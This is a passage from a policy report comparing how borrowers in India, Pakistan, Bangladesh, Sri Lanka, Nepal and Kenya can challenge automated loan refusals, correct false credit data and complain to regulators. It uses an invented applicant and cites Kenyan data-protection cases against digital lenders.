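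Both codes require a more senior level of the company to hear disputes about staff decisions. This is the closest that India's lending rules come to human review, and it dates from a time when loan officers refused loans and branch managers could overrule them.

The codes refer to decisions of the lender's "functionaries", meaning its staff. The better reading is that this covers automated refusals too, because the company made the decision whatever tool it used, and someone senior has to hear the dispute. A lender could argue that nobody on its staff made the decision, but customers would then lose the right to a review because no person had assessed their application. The rule doesn't say what the senior person must examine, though, so she could read the same score and confirm the refusal.

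The RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, supports the broader reading of responsibility. He told a banking conference in August 2026 that the bank, not the algorithm, must answer for decisions (Raj, 2026, *RBI Governor on AI Adoption*). A speech doesn't create a right, but this one would make it awkward for a lender to tell the ombudsman that no one was responsible for an automated decision.

### Whether anyone can audit the score

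In 2021 an RBI working group recommended that lenders' algorithms be auditable, so that an auditor could see the minimum standards for a loan and any potentially discriminatory factors. The digital lending chapter for finance companies still doesn't require this. It only requires lenders to obtain at least the applicant's age, occupation and income before lending, and to keep that information for audit. An auditor could use those records to check whether the lender had assessed applicants' ability to repay, but not which inputs led to a refusal.

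An RBI committee published its FREE-AI report (Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence) in August 2025. Its 26 recommendations included AI policies approved by company boards, stronger consumer protection and audits of AI systems. The committee drew on a survey of 612 financial institutions, of which 127 were using or developing AI. Only 15 percent of the 127 used tools such as SHAP to interpret their models, and only 18 percent kept audit logs. Someone reviewing a disputed decision at most of these institutions might therefore have found no record of how the system reached it.

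The RBI has since made part of this a matter of supervision. Its June 2026 draft called for strong human oversight of all AI-driven decisions and the ability to shut a model down immediately if its outputs were harmful or wrong, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). On 3 December 2026 it issued guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI and models bought from other firms. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* reports that institutions need a board-approved risk framework and independent validation of outside models.

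Independent validation could catch a model that misreads repayment messages from a particular bank, or one that scores women badly. It would do so for everyone at once, without any borrower having to complain. But a validator tests whether the model works well overall, and a model can pass despite thousands of wrong refusals because even good credit scoring produces many errors. "Human oversight" is also ambiguous. For a lender that decides on loans within minutes, it more likely means staff monitoring the model's results than a person reviewing each refusal.

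The RBI has a reason not to regulate automated lending too strictly. In TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans* (2026), RBI head Malhotra argues that AI can approve people whom a human lender would have turned down. This is plausible for applicants without a credit history, so a general ban on automated decisions would hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. But it doesn't justify withholding the reasons from applicants whom the software refuses.

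### India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act

India's general data protection law won't fill these gaps soon. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, and the government published the rules needed to apply it on 13 November 2025. Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* explains that the rules on the new Data Protection Board took effect at once, with those on consent managers (firms that handle people's consents for them) following after a year and the core duties after 18 months. Conventus Law puts the end of that period at 13 May 2027, so as of December 2026 a refused applicant can't yet use the Act against a lender.

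When the Act applies, it will give a borrower four rights: to access her data, to have it corrected or erased, to have a grievance dealt with, and to nominate someone to exercise these rights if she dies or becomes incapacitated. None of these rights lets her object to an automated decision, ask a person to review it, or demand an explanation of its logic.

The committee under the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna that drafted India's first data protection bill in 2018 considered a right against automated decisions but left it out. It thought that duties on companies to prevent discrimination would deal with the problem better than objections from individuals. The 2023 Act dropped much of the committee's draft, but it also lacks this right.

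The most useful provision for a borrower is in section 8, which requires a company to ensure that personal data are complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use them to make a decision affecting someone. If a lender's software misses the message confirming a repayment and counts the loan as unpaid, the lender may have broken this duty even if its model works as designed. The applicant could ask for a summary of her data, point to the false entry and have it corrected. But the Act doesn't require the lender to score her again.

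The 2025 rules give companies up to 90 days to respond to a grievance, which is longer than most app loans last. Penalties under the Act can reach ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion), but the money goes to the state rather than to the person harmed. Anyone who files a false or frivolous complaint risks a fine of up to ₹10,000, which can be more than the loan they applied for.

Until May 2027, a borrower in India can use older, weaker privacy rules from 2011. These let people review and correct information they have given a company, and require the company's grievance officer to resolve complaints within a month. If software infers from a borrower's messages that she has an unpaid loan, that inference may not count as information she gave, so the lender could refuse to show it to her.

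### Pakistan

The Securities and Exchange Commission of Pakistan (SECP) regulates the finance companies behind the country's loan apps. In December 2022 it issued Circular 15, which sets standards for digital lending. In a press release the following month, it said it had issued the circular because of complaints about mis-selling, inflated charges and undue access to customers' data (SECP, 2023).

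In Pakistan, SECP (2022) announced that lenders may not access a borrower's phone book, contact list or photo gallery, even with her consent. They may contact only people she has named as guarantors, and only if those people agreed when the lender approved the loan. Lenders may not store borrowers' data on cloud servers outside the country, and they must follow a complaints procedure that goes beyond the one for other finance companies.

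Ruling out consent matters because an applicant who urgently needs money will grant almost any permission. The ban also protects the applicant's relatives and colleagues, who never applied for a loan and could not have objected to the app copying their numbers. ProPakistani reports that Google introduced a policy for personal loan apps in Pakistan on 31 May 2023, in collaboration with the SECP. An app that breaks the rules can therefore lose its main way of reaching customers.

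The circular did much less for people whom a lender refuses. The practices that prompted it mostly affected people who had already borrowed, and its disclosure rules cover the loan's amount, duration, instalments and charges. The SECP later limited the size of very small loans and how much one person could owe across lenders. An applicant who is refused because of such a limit needs to know the reason, since she may appear to have reached the limit when another lender has simply failed to record her repayment.

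A refused applicant also needs to check who the lender is. Microfinance banks make many of the loans offered through the mobile wallets Easypaisa and JazzCash, and these banks answer to the State Bank of Pakistan, the central bank, rather than the SECP.

Pakistan has drafted data protection bills for years. In July 2023 the federal cabinet approved one that included a version of the European right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but parliament had not enacted it by late 2025. Without such a law, borrowers have no general right to see the data behind a loan refusal, whatever the type of lender.

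### Bangladesh

The best-known phone loan in Bangladesh is the one City Bank offers through bKash, on much the same model as M-Shwari. When it launched in December 2021, customers could borrow up to 20,000 taka for three months at 9 percent a year.

That price helps to explain why the bank would be cautious. A loan of 20,000 taka repaid in three equal monthly instalments earns about 300 taka in interest. If one borrower repays nothing, the bank needs the interest from about 67 good loans of the same size to cover the loss. At M-Shwari's fee of 7.5 percent, it would need about 13. The lower price is much better for people who get the loan, but it gives the bank a reason to set a strict cut-off and leaves it little money for reviewing refusals.

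City Bank makes the loan decision, but if a refused customer's bKash records are wrong, only bKash can correct them at the source. If City Bank doesn't resolve her complaint, she can take it to Bangladesh Bank, the central bank, which runs a complaints hotline.

A borrower in Bangladesh may also have data protection rights. The interim government issued a Personal Data Protection Ordinance in November 2025 that included rights of access and correction. Under the constitution, however, an ordinance lapses 30 days after the government lays it before parliament unless parliament passes it into law. Voters elected a new parliament in February 2026. Anyone relying on the ordinance therefore first has to check whether parliament passed it, in what form, and when its duties on companies start.

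### Sri Lanka and Nepal

Sri Lanka's Personal Data Protection Act of 2022 comes closest to Kenya's. Section 18 lets a person ask a company to review a decision based solely on automated processing. The company must answer within 21 working days and explain any refusal, and the person can appeal to the Data Protection Authority.

Section 18 is much narrower than Kenya's section 35 because it covers only decisions with an "irreversible and continuous" impact on a person's legal rights and freedoms. Refusal of a small loan that the borrower can apply for again next month would rarely qualify, but a long series of refusals based on one false record might.

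Sri Lanka's exceptions are also wider in effect than Kenya's, because the exceptions for contract and consent remove the right to a review. In Kenya, a lender that relies on the contract exception probably still has to review the decision if the applicant asks. A Sri Lankan lender could say that the automated decision was necessary for entering into a loan contract, and the applicant would have to argue that the decision did not need to be made by software alone. The right may therefore do little for most people refused a phone loan.

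It is also unclear when borrowers will be able to request a review under section 18. The government had planned to bring the main provisions into force in March 2025 but postponed them. An amendment in October 2025 lets the minister set the date by official notice, and lenders have no duty to review decisions under the section until then.

The Act covers any company that processes personal data. Sri Lanka's central bank regulates banks and licensed finance companies, but many online lenders have operated outside its supervision. A right under the Act could therefore protect these lenders' customers more than the banking rules do.

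Nepal's Individual Privacy Act of 2018 gives people no right to contest an automated decision, so a person refused a phone loan there depends on the bank's own complaints procedure and on Nepal Rastra Bank, the central bank.

### What a refused applicant can demand

At the end of 2026, the woman whose lender counted a repaid loan as unpaid can ask for different things depending on her country and, in India, on the type of lender.

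| Where she applied | What she can demand | From whom | By when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indian bank | The main reasons in writing, and a hearing by someone more senior | The bank, then the RBI ombudsman | Reasons within the bank's published time limit, a reply to a complaint within 30 days |
| Indian finance company's app | A hearing of her complaint by someone more senior, but no reasons | The finance company, then the RBI ombudsman | 30 days |
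| Pakistani finance company's app | An answer through the complaints procedure, but no new decision | The finance company, then the SECP | No deadline for reconsidering a refusal |
| City Bank loan through bKash | An answer to her complaint, and access and correction if the ordinance remains in force | City Bank, bKash for its own records, then Bangladesh Bank | Depends on the complaints procedure and the ordinance |
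| Sri Lankan lender | A review under section 18 once it is in force and if her case qualifies | The lender, then the Data Protection Authority | 21 working days |

Indian bank customers are in the best position. If a bank tells a customer that it found an unpaid loan, she can send the repayment receipt the same day. The bank does not have to approve her, but it would have to respond to evidence that its stated reason was false.

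A finance company's customer in India has an officer to complain to and a deadline, but she doesn't know what to complain about. She might guess that the company refused her because her income is too low or she asked for too much, and not consider that a loan she has already repaid could be the reason. In Kenya she could request her data and should receive them within seven days. In India she won't have a comparable right until May 2027.

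### Conduct rules or individual rights

Some scholars and policymakers think poor borrowers gain more from conduct rules than from rights they have to exercise themselves. David Medine and Gayatri Murthy argued in CGAP's *Making Data Work for the Poor* (2020) that consent puts too much of the burden on customers, who can't realistically read the terms or refuse them. They proposed limiting companies to legitimate uses of data, whether or not the customer consents.

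A rough calculation suggests that a ban on reading contact lists would reach far more people than a right to review. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 people a month, one in a hundred asks for a review, and one review in five succeeds. The right to review would change 200 decisions a month. The ban would cover all 100,000 people, including those who can't read the notice, can't spare a day for a complaint or are afraid of the lender. Rights also tend to favour people with more education and time, because they are more likely to use them.

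The calculation leaves out which harms each approach can address. A regulator can ban access to contact lists because it knows in advance that such access is harmful. It can't write a rule that restores a repayment missing from one woman's record, and an inspector who samples a lender's files is unlikely to find the error. She is best placed to notice it, if she can see the record. An inspector with the whole loan book is better placed to detect an unfair rule, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

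Conduct rules also apply only to the types of lender the regulator chooses to cover. India's duty to give reasons applies to banks but not finance companies, and Kenya's lending rules apply to app lenders but not banks. In each country, borrowers from lenders that aren't covered may have the same complaint as borrowers from those that are. A data protection law avoids most of these gaps because its coverage depends on the data rather than the type of licence.

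Neither approach works well unless a regulator enforces it. An unlicensed app that ignores a ban on reading contacts will also ignore a request for human review. Individual complaints can help an understaffed regulator, since a hundred reports of the same false entry suggest a broken parser. But borrowers can report such errors only if they know enough about why they were refused.

The duty to give reasons fits both approaches. It is a conduct rule, because the lender must comply without being asked, and it also gives each applicant the information she needs to pursue her own case. India has applied it to small bank loans for more than two decades, so the RBI could extend the same wording to finance companies. No published study seems to show how specific the banks' reasons are in practice, or how often customers who receive them get the decision changed. The RBI could find out by sampling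 rejection letters before it extended the duty.

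## Correcting wrong data

Lenders, phone companies and credit bureaus copy data from one another, so an error corrected in one place can remain in another. Suppose the unpaid loan in the invented applicant's file belonged to the previous owner of her phone number, who had borrowed from a second lender. That lender still texts reminders to the number, and the lender assessing her application read one of them and counted the loan as hers. Removing the loan lowers z from −0.5 to −1.4 and her estimated chance of default from 38 to 20 percent, below the cut-off of 25 percent.

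### The lender's file

She should first request her data from the lender that refused her. Under the General Regulations published by Kenya Law, the lender must tell her which companies received her data and, if it knows, the source of any data it did not collect from her. If the reply names a text from the second lender on a given date, she knows what she has to disprove. She could do that with a phone company record showing that she got the number after the loan was taken out.

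The borrower can then request a correction and attach the record. The regulations cover data that are "untrue, inaccurate, outdated, incomplete or misleading", not only false data. If the lender declines, it must give its reasons in writing within seven days.

If the lender disputes her proof, she can ask it to restrict the entry. It then has 14 days to mark the entry as restricted and notify the companies it shared the data with. After that, the lender may store the entry but not use it, so it could not count the disputed loan against her. The lender can refuse a request that is clearly unfounded or excessive.

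A correction may not last if the lender's software recounts unpaid loans from her messages each time it scores her. If someone changes the 1 to a 0 in the database, the program will find the reminder and restore the 1 when she reapplies. The lender has to set the program to ignore that message, or she has to get the sender to stop the reminders. The Data Protection Act also covers people who have never been a company's customer, so she can ask the second lender to take her number off the debtor's file. The 2025 draft lending rules from the Central Bank of Kenya (CBK) required lenders to update customers' contact details at least every two years, so a lender could comply and still text the wrong person for most of that time.

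### The phone company's records

The same rights and deadlines apply to Safaricom, but its records contain no error in this case, because the second lender did send a reminder to that number. The mistake was to assume that the number identified one particular person.

Other applicants do need the phone company to correct something, such as a SIM card registered under someone else's identity number. A woman who lost her phone and changed numbers may have years of mobile-money history under the old one. If she had the same figures as the invented applicant, plus two more years of history under the lost number, adding those years would cut her estimated chance of default from 38 to 18 percent. She could argue that the lender's record is incomplete. She could also ask the phone company to send her history to the lender. This can take 30 days, and the company may charge her a fee to cover its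 expenses.

When a borrower asks a company to correct her data, section 40 of the Data Protection Act requires it to take reasonable steps to notify those it shared the data with of her request. That notice should reach a partner bank such as NCBA. It won't reach an app lender that copied texts from her handset, because the phone company has no record of who did so.

### The credit bureau's file

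Kenya Law's *The Banking (Credit Reference Bureau) Regulations* (2020) require Kenyan bureaus to keep a database that users can search by identity, passport or tax number, so a stranger's debt should stay in the stranger's file. The debt gets into the applicant's file if a lender matches it to her through the phone number and reports it under her identity number.

A borrower can get a free report from each bureau once a year and another within 30 days of an adverse action notice. Lenders must send that notice when they refuse a loan, raise a charge or reduce an amount wholly or partly because of bureau data. The definition of adverse action covers loans "existing or applied for", so a borrower who was offered a tenth of what she requested could also be entitled to a notice. The bureau must supply the report within five working days, and the report must name the lender behind each negative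 entry. She also has a right to her bureau score and a description of how the bureau calculated it.

The bureau regulations also require a bank, microfinance bank or savings cooperative that declines a credit application to immediately tell the customer why, in writing. CBK's lending rules don't impose this duty on banks, but an applicant for an M-Shwari loan could rely on the bureau regulations. NCBA might reply that the duty applies only when a bank has used a credit score, because it is in a regulation about the use of credit scores, but the sentence that creates the duty has no such limit. The duty doesn't cover app lenders.

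These institutions also may not refuse someone solely because of her bureau score. The large Nairobi bank that bases 85 percent of its final score on bureau data probably complies, because the rest comes from its own score.

To dispute an entry, the customer writes to the bureau. The bureau then has five working days to attach a warning to the entry and ask the lender to confirm the facts. The lender has 21 days to investigate and tell every bureau whether to delete, correct or keep the entry. If the investigation is not finished by then, the bureau must delete the entry as the customer asked. This is the customer's strongest protection in the process, because an unfinished investigation is decided in her favour.

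| Who holds the data | How she sees them | How long a correction takes | Who else has to hear of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lender | Free access request, 7 days | 14 days | Companies it shared the data with |
| Phone company | Free access request, 7 days | 14 days | Partner banks, but not apps that read the handset |
| Credit bureau | Free report, 5 working days | Up to 5 working days to contact the lender, then 21 days | Banks, microfinance banks and savings cooperatives that drew a report in the past 12 months |

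After correcting an entry, the bureau has five working days to notify recent users of the data. The process can take about five weeks from the borrower's letter to that notice, which is longer than most phone loans last. Writing directly to the lender that filed the entry may be quicker. Once a lender knows of an error, it has five days to tell the bureaus, which have two working days to update their files.

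Bureaus send the correction notice to "subscribers", which the regulations define as banks, microfinance banks and savings cooperatives. An app lender that refused an applicant because of the false entry may therefore not receive it, although another clause requires bureaus to inform everyone the information may affect.

Read literally, one sentence lets a bureau charge the customer for its investigation if the disputed information "turns out to be false", which would mean charging customers whose complaints were correct. The drafters presumably meant that the customer's claim turned out to be false.

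Paying a stranger's Sh2,000 debt to clear a wrong listing would probably make things worse. Bureaus keep a default on file for five years after the debt is settled, so paying could leave a settled default under the wrongly listed person's own identity number. But if she neither pays nor disputes the entry, the five years never start, because there is no settlement date.

### Warnings before a listing

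It is best to stop a false entry before the lender sends it to a credit bureau. The 2020 regulations require non-bank lenders that report to bureaus to warn the customer at least 30 days ahead, unless her contract sets a shorter period. Lenders report a loan as a default when it becomes non-performing. The regulations also require all lenders to warn her a month before that happens, or two weeks before if repayments are due more often than monthly. If she objects that the information is wrong, the lender can't submit it until it has corrected the information or told her again that it is accurate.

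The Central Bank of Kenya's (CBK) 2025 draft kept the 30-day notice period and the option of a shorter contractual one, but set a minimum of seven days for loans whose "repayment interval is less than thirty days". That wording excludes a loan due in exactly 30 days, the classic Kenyan phone loan, so a lender could argue that its contract may set any notice period for such a loan, even one day. CBK probably intended the seven-day minimum to cover every short loan.

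The draft also required a lender to correct its records promptly when "a person or a customer" reported that the lender had sent false information to a bureau. The word "person" would help the hypothetical applicant, because she has never been the second lender's customer.

Neither text permits a negative listing for Sh1,000 or less, but that amount includes charges. Under the draft, interest on a defaulted loan could grow until it equalled the principal, so an unpaid loan of Sh800 could become a debt of Sh1,600 and be listed.

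As with the duty to give reasons, it is unclear whether these provisions are in the final rules. The Central Bank of Kenya (CBK) impact statement gives no notice periods. The draft applied repayments to interest first, then to fees and principal, but the rules published by October 2026 reverse that order, according to Business Daily's *Unease over 'unclear' CBK rules on distribution of repaid loans*. CBK could have changed the seven-day minimum too.

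Lenders mostly send warnings by text. If a borrower's number has been reassigned, the warning goes to the new owner instead. She should not ignore it, because it may be her only sign that someone is about to link a debt to her number.

### Deleting small defaults in bulk

Kenya has also removed listings without examining them individually. When CBK introduced the Sh1,000 floor in April 2020, it had the bureaus delist people who owed less than that and stopped unregulated app lenders from submitting data. In November 2022 it announced a "credit repair framework" for overdue mobile loans with terms of up to 30 days from banks, microfinance banks and mortgage companies. Lenders were to write off at least half of what each borrower owed, change the borrower's status from non-performing to performing, and agree on a repayment plan for the rest, to end in May 2023. CBK expected the framework to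 cover about 4.2 million people and Sh30 billion of loans, or roughly Sh7,000 per person.

Such a measure has an advantage over a dispute for someone wrongly listed, because she doesn't have to prove anything. But a lender that can no longer see defaults has to spread their cost over all applicants. The invented lender's average applicant has 0.2 unpaid loans. If the lender lost that input and refitted its model, the constant would rise by roughly 0.18 (0.2 × 0.9). The lender would then approve the invented applicant, with an estimate of about 23 percent. But it would refuse someone with a clean record whose estimate was 23 percent before the change, because hers would rise to about 27 percent.

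The size of this effect in Kenya is unclear, and no published study seems to have tracked whether the 4.2 million borrowers borrowed again and repaid. A bank also keeps its own repayment records, so a cleaner credit bureau file would have helped people who had defaulted there mostly when they applied to other lenders.

### Credit bureau disputes in India

Indian borrowers get less help with the lender's own file, at least until the new data protection law applies in May 2027, but they can get their credit bureau file more easily. Each of India's four credit bureaus must give them one free full report a year, including their score. Under the Credit Information Companies (Regulation) Act of 2005, they can also ask the lender that considered their application for a copy of the report it used. This helps applicants to finance companies who were given no reasons for the decision.

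Rules the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) issued in October 2023 require lenders that have a borrower's contact details to alert her when they report a default in her name to a credit bureau. Credit bureaus must alert her when a lender checks her credit report. An alert about a loan she has never heard of is often the first sign that someone else's debt is in her file. Indian lenders send the default alert when they report the default, whereas in Kenya the warning comes before the default is reported.

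In India, a credit bureau can't correct a lender's entry until the lender confirms the change. The bureau and lender have 30 days from the borrower's complaint to resolve it, and the lender may take up to 21 of those days to send corrected data or refuse. From the 31st day, whichever of them caused the delay owes the borrower ₹100 a day. If a correction takes 75 days, the borrower should receive ₹4,500.

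That sum is trivial for a large lender, but thousands of late corrections would add up. She doesn't have to prove any loss to receive it. The Kenyan dispute procedure has no such payment, but its remedy is stronger for someone who mainly wants the entry gone, because the entry is removed if the lender misses its deadline. An Indian lender can keep a disputed entry on file for as long as it is willing to pay. If it replies on time but wrongly insists that the loan is hers, it owes no compensation for delay, and she has to go to the ombudsman.

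### Whether the lender has to score her again

The hypothetical applicant gets the false loan removed, and the lender's formula would now approve her, but her refusal still stands. Kenya's correction rules require the lender to repair the entry and the bureau to notify recent users, but they don't require anyone to run the model again. The same is true of India's bureau rules.

Section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act comes closest to requiring a lender to reconsider a loan decision after correcting the borrower's data. It lets the borrower ask for a new decision, but she has to request this in addition to the correction. She would do best to ask the lender in one letter to correct the entry and then decide again.

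She can also argue from the right to correction itself. Kenya's data protection regulator treats a credit score as personal data. A score of 38 percent calculated from someone else's debt is inaccurate, or at least misleading, and a lender can correct it only by recalculating it. On this argument, the lender would have to produce a new score, though not necessarily a new decision. This reading of the General Regulations seems reasonable, but she couldn't count on a regulator or court accepting it.

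For a small loan, most people will apply again rather than contest a refusal. The Kenyan lender that Chen and colleagues studied accepts new applications 30 days after a refusal, so reapplying can be as quick as arguing. Reapplying works only if the correction has reached the data the model uses and the model hasn't changed much. With the refitted constant of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the invented applicant's corrected estimate would be 23 percent, still low enough for approval. Someone with a corrected estimate of 24 percent under the old model would be refused under the new one, and couldn't know that her correct data would have qualified her when she first applied.

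A rule could close this gap at little cost by requiring lenders to rerun the model whenever they correct an input used in a recent refusal or limit cut, and to send the applicant the result. No employee would need to review the case. Lenders could object that an applicant's finances may have changed since she applied, but they could use current data for the other inputs. The harder part is tracking which decisions used the corrected entries, but lenders already need those records to explain a refusal.

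### Errors that correction cannot reach

Some of the data a lender holds about an applicant is inferred, and she may have trouble proving an inference false. If software labels her payments to a shop as betting because the shop's name resembles a bookmaker's, she can show the receipts, but only if she sees the label. An average weekly inflow of Sh3,000 is harder to contest. Every transaction behind it may be accurate, yet the figure leaves out the cash she takes at her stall. She can call the data incomplete and offer a sales book, but the lender can answer that the figure measures money entering her M-Pesa account and is correct. Creditinfo's estimates of cash flow for people with missing records raise the same problem, since an estimate can be far from the truth even when every entry is correct.

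A true entry can be a poor guide to whether a borrower will repay. She may have paid one loan four months late because she was in hospital, and paid on time ever since. A Kenyan bureau must still keep the default on file for five years after she settled it, regardless of why she paid late. If she disputes an entry and loses, she can have the bureau attach a statement of up to 100 words saying why she thinks the entry is inaccurate, but the statement isn't meant for explaining accurate entries. A scoring model is unlikely to use the statement, so it probably helps only if a person reviews her application.

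Correcting data does not help the second invented applicant, whose short history and small inflow are recorded correctly. She may well repay a loan, but the lender would refuse her again on the same data.

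## Where complaints go and what regulators have done with them

When a lender rejects or ignores a complaint, the borrower needs an outside body that can make the lender act. Kenya has several such bodies, each responsible for a different part of the problem, while India sends most complaints about lenders to a single ombudsman.

### Kenya's three regulators

In Kenya, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) takes complaints about personal data, and the Central Bank of Kenya (CBK) supervises the lenders it licenses. The Competition Authority of Kenya handles misleading or unfair business practices, including hidden loan charges. In an allAfrica article, Mutiso, of the lenders' association, says he wants CBK to take the lead on AI in finance so that no lender answers to five agencies over one model. A single lead regulator would also help borrowers, because refused applicants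 currently have to work out which office handles their complaint.

The Competition Authority received 355 complaints about digital lenders in the year to June 2025, up from 67 the year before, according to Mwanaspoti's *Complaints about digital lenders jump five times*. Nelson Mwongela complained that African Capital, a licensed lender, had added charges to a loan of Sh177,720 until he owed Sh500,000. After the authority intervened, the lender waived the inflated amount and closed the account. Gibson Mwenda complained that within two months of lending to him, Mwananchi Credit had seized the vehicle he earned his living with. The authority advised him to go to the Small Claims Court.

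The authority closed some other cases because the complainants had no evidence. A borrower can use her contract and a statement to prove that a lender inflated her balance, but she has no such papers when a lender refuses her a loan.

### How the ODPC handles a complaint

A person can complain to the ODPC orally, in writing or through its website, and the office has branches in eight towns. Staff first check that the complaint falls within the office's mandate, as the outgoing commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, explained in allAfrica's *Kassait* (2026). The office then asks the company for its response, its evidence and an explanation of how it got the person's data.

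The High Court of Kenya's *Mulla Pride Limited v Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* (2025) sets out what the commissioner can do after a complaint. She can summon witnesses and demand documents or access to stored data, and she has 90 days to finish investigating. If she finds a breach, she can issue an enforcement notice that gives the company at least 21 days to correct it. Ignoring the notice is a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

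The commissioner can also impose a penalty of up to Sh5 million or 1 percent of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. A lender with a turnover of Sh100 million would pay at most Sh1 million. Penalties go to the ODPC, so a complainant gets money only if the commissioner separately orders compensation. Either side can appeal to the High Court within 30 days.

The 90-day limit, which Parliament presumably set to make the regulator work faster, can leave complainants without a decision. In the Mulla Pride case, the ODPC told the court that it had not dealt with an early batch of complaints about digital lenders because they had fallen outside the limit.

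### What the numbers show

The ODPC publishes running totals that combine all sectors. The May 2025 figures come from its entry for an international prize, *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), and the later ones from allAfrica's *ODPC Issues 184 Compensation Orders to Data Protection Complainants* (2026).

| Total since the office began work | 31 May 2025 | January 2026 |
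| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints received | 7,611 | 9,061 |
| Determinations (formal decisions) | 247 | 357 |
| Compensation orders | 134 | 184 |
| Enforcement notices | 112 | 134 |
| Penalty notices | 19 | 20 |
| Cases settled by negotiation or mediation | 52 | 84 |

Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) described 7,497 complaints as resolved by May 2025. Determinations and settlements account for 299 of them, or 4 percent. Some of the others must have fallen outside its mandate, and some companies may have fixed the problem as soon as the ODPC wrote to them. The totals don't show how many complainants got what they asked for. By January 2026 the ODPC had issued about one compensation order for every 49 complaints.

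The share of determinations involving digital lenders is uncertain. Business Daily's *Spam messaging, doxing* puts it at a third of those issued in 2024, without naming a source. Reported totals for that year also differ. Ndungu (2025), in *Unauthorised marketing, consent violations top ODPC 2024 Determinations report*, gives 34, while TechTrendsKE's *Kenya Data Protection Crackdown* gives 51. A third would be between 11 and 17 cases.

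Ndungu's figure comes from an analysis by the Data Privacy and Governance Society of Kenya, a private association. About 47 percent of the determinations it covered led to awards of Sh25,000 to Sh1.2 million. The analysis also lists her own complaint against a credit company as a negotiated settlement, but she doubts that description.

### Three lenders that never answered

In April 2023 the ODPC fined Whitepath, which runs the loan apps Instarcash and Zuricash, the maximum Sh5 million. About 150 customers had complained that the company read their contact lists and sent unwanted messages, and it had ignored an enforcement notice.

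In November 2024 Whitepath's agents began calling Dennis Caleb Owuor to demand that he repay another person's loan. They told him he was the guarantor, but he had never agreed to that, and the company wouldn't explain how it had listed him, according to Innovation Village. Owuor complained to Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), and Whitepath did not reply to the office's letter. The commissioner found that the company had no legal basis for using his data and had failed to tell him it was doing so. She ordered it to pay him Sh250,000, delete his data and prove it had done so.

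The payment was compensation for Owuor, as Mwanaspoti's *Digital lender Whitepath fined again for data privacy violation* makes clear, though some outlets called it a fine, as in TechCabal's *Kenyan digital lender Whitepath fined $2,000 for unlawful data use* (2025). Press reports don't mention whether Whitepath has paid. The commissioner also ordered it to pay Sh450,000 to a woman it had messaged about a customer's debt, according to Odhiambo's *Fridah Kemunto Obuba vs. Whitepath Company Limited*. The maximum penalty evidently did not stop the company from pursuing people for others' debts.

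The second lender, Fingrow Capital, is a microfinance company. CIPIT's *Kennedy Omondi Ochieng Vs Fingrow Capital Limited* names the parties, and Kenyans.co.ke's *Lenders Risk Paying Compensation for Sharing Clients’ Financial Data Without Consent* gives the details. Ochieng had taken a loan and discussed repayment with Fingrow by phone. According to his complaint, the company then emailed his payslips, six months of bank statements, identity card and promotion letter to ABC Bank's customer service address, where several people could read them. It also sent them to his colleagues and guarantor.

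Fingrow never replied to the ODPC, so the commissioner treated the facts as undisputed. Under section 30 of the Data Protection Act, a company needs a lawful basis for disclosing personal data, and Fingrow had shown none. She ordered it to pay Ochieng Sh200,000, noting that damage under the Act includes distress as well as financial loss. There is no public account of whether he received the money.

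The ODPC's *Anderson Waithaka Maina versus Payablu Credit t/a Tumacash Limited* (2026) is closer to the case of the invented applicant whose phone number had belonged to someone else. Maina received messages demanding that he repay a loan he had never taken, and they continued after he disputed the loan with the lender. On 10 December 2025 he asked the ODPC to have his data deleted and to award him compensation. The office wrote to the lender six weeks later, got no answer, and decided the case on 11 March 2026, a day after the 90-day limit.

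The commissioner found Tumacash liable because it had not shown that its use of Maina's data was lawful. She ordered no compensation and did not explain why, although she had awarded it against Whitepath and Fingrow when they were similarly unresponsive. She issued an enforcement notice because the lender had failed to answer the ODPC. In the determination, she did not order the lender to delete Maina's data, find out whose loan it was or check whether it had reported him to a credit bureau.

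A lender that responds to a complaint but withholds its records can fare better than one that doesn't respond. Eric Kariuki complained about calls over a loan, though he had not agreed to be its guarantor or emergency contact. Ceres Tech, which runs the Lemon Cash app, refused to give investigators access to its system, and he could not prove that the calls came from the company. The commissioner found the company liable for obstruction but not for breaching his rights, according to a summary by MZIZI Africa. Borrowers contesting a score would face the same difficulty, because the evidence they need is in the lender's system.

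### What happens on appeal

Mulla Pride, the company behind the KeCredit and FairKash apps, tried to overturn a Sh2,975,000 penalty imposed in September 2023. People had complained about harassing messages to their contacts and demands to repay loans they had already repaid or never taken. The company filed a constitutional petition instead of an ordinary appeal, and in July 2025 the High Court dismissed it for that reason, without deciding whether the penalty was fair. Later that year the court upheld a Sh2.6 million penalty against Ceres Tech over unwanted promotional messages and calls, as Business Daily reported.

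Lenders have also won. The court set aside a Sh700,000 award against Premier Credit because the ODPC's process was fundamentally flawed, according to MZIZI Africa's *Premier Credit Limited v Maina Kimaru* (2025). In another June 2025 case, against a medical laboratory, the court stressed that the ODPC must follow a fair procedure (CM Advocates' *Legal Boundaries of Data Commissioner’s Enforcement Powers* (2025)).

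A judgment of 12 November 2026 casts doubt on the ODPC's power to award compensation. A patient had found a camera pointing at the examination table in a clinic, and the ODPC ordered the clinic to pay her Sh1.25 million. The High Court set the award aside because the office had not heard the parties. According to *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* (Rijo, 2026), the judge also found that the Data Protection Act gives people a right to compensation but doesn't expressly let the commissioner decide whether they suffered damage. The commissioner's power to order payment comes from a 2021 regulation, and the judge left its validity for a separate case.

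The ruling did not cancel the other compensation orders. In 2025 another High Court judge dismissed a petition that accused the ODPC of using powers reserved for the court (Oraro's *High Court Affirms Extent of ODPC’s Powers and Jurisdiction*). But a lender facing a new award now has an argument worth taking to court, and few people with a small award could afford to fight an appeal. The patient complained in December 2023, and her case returns to the ODPC in January 2027.

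### India's ombudsman

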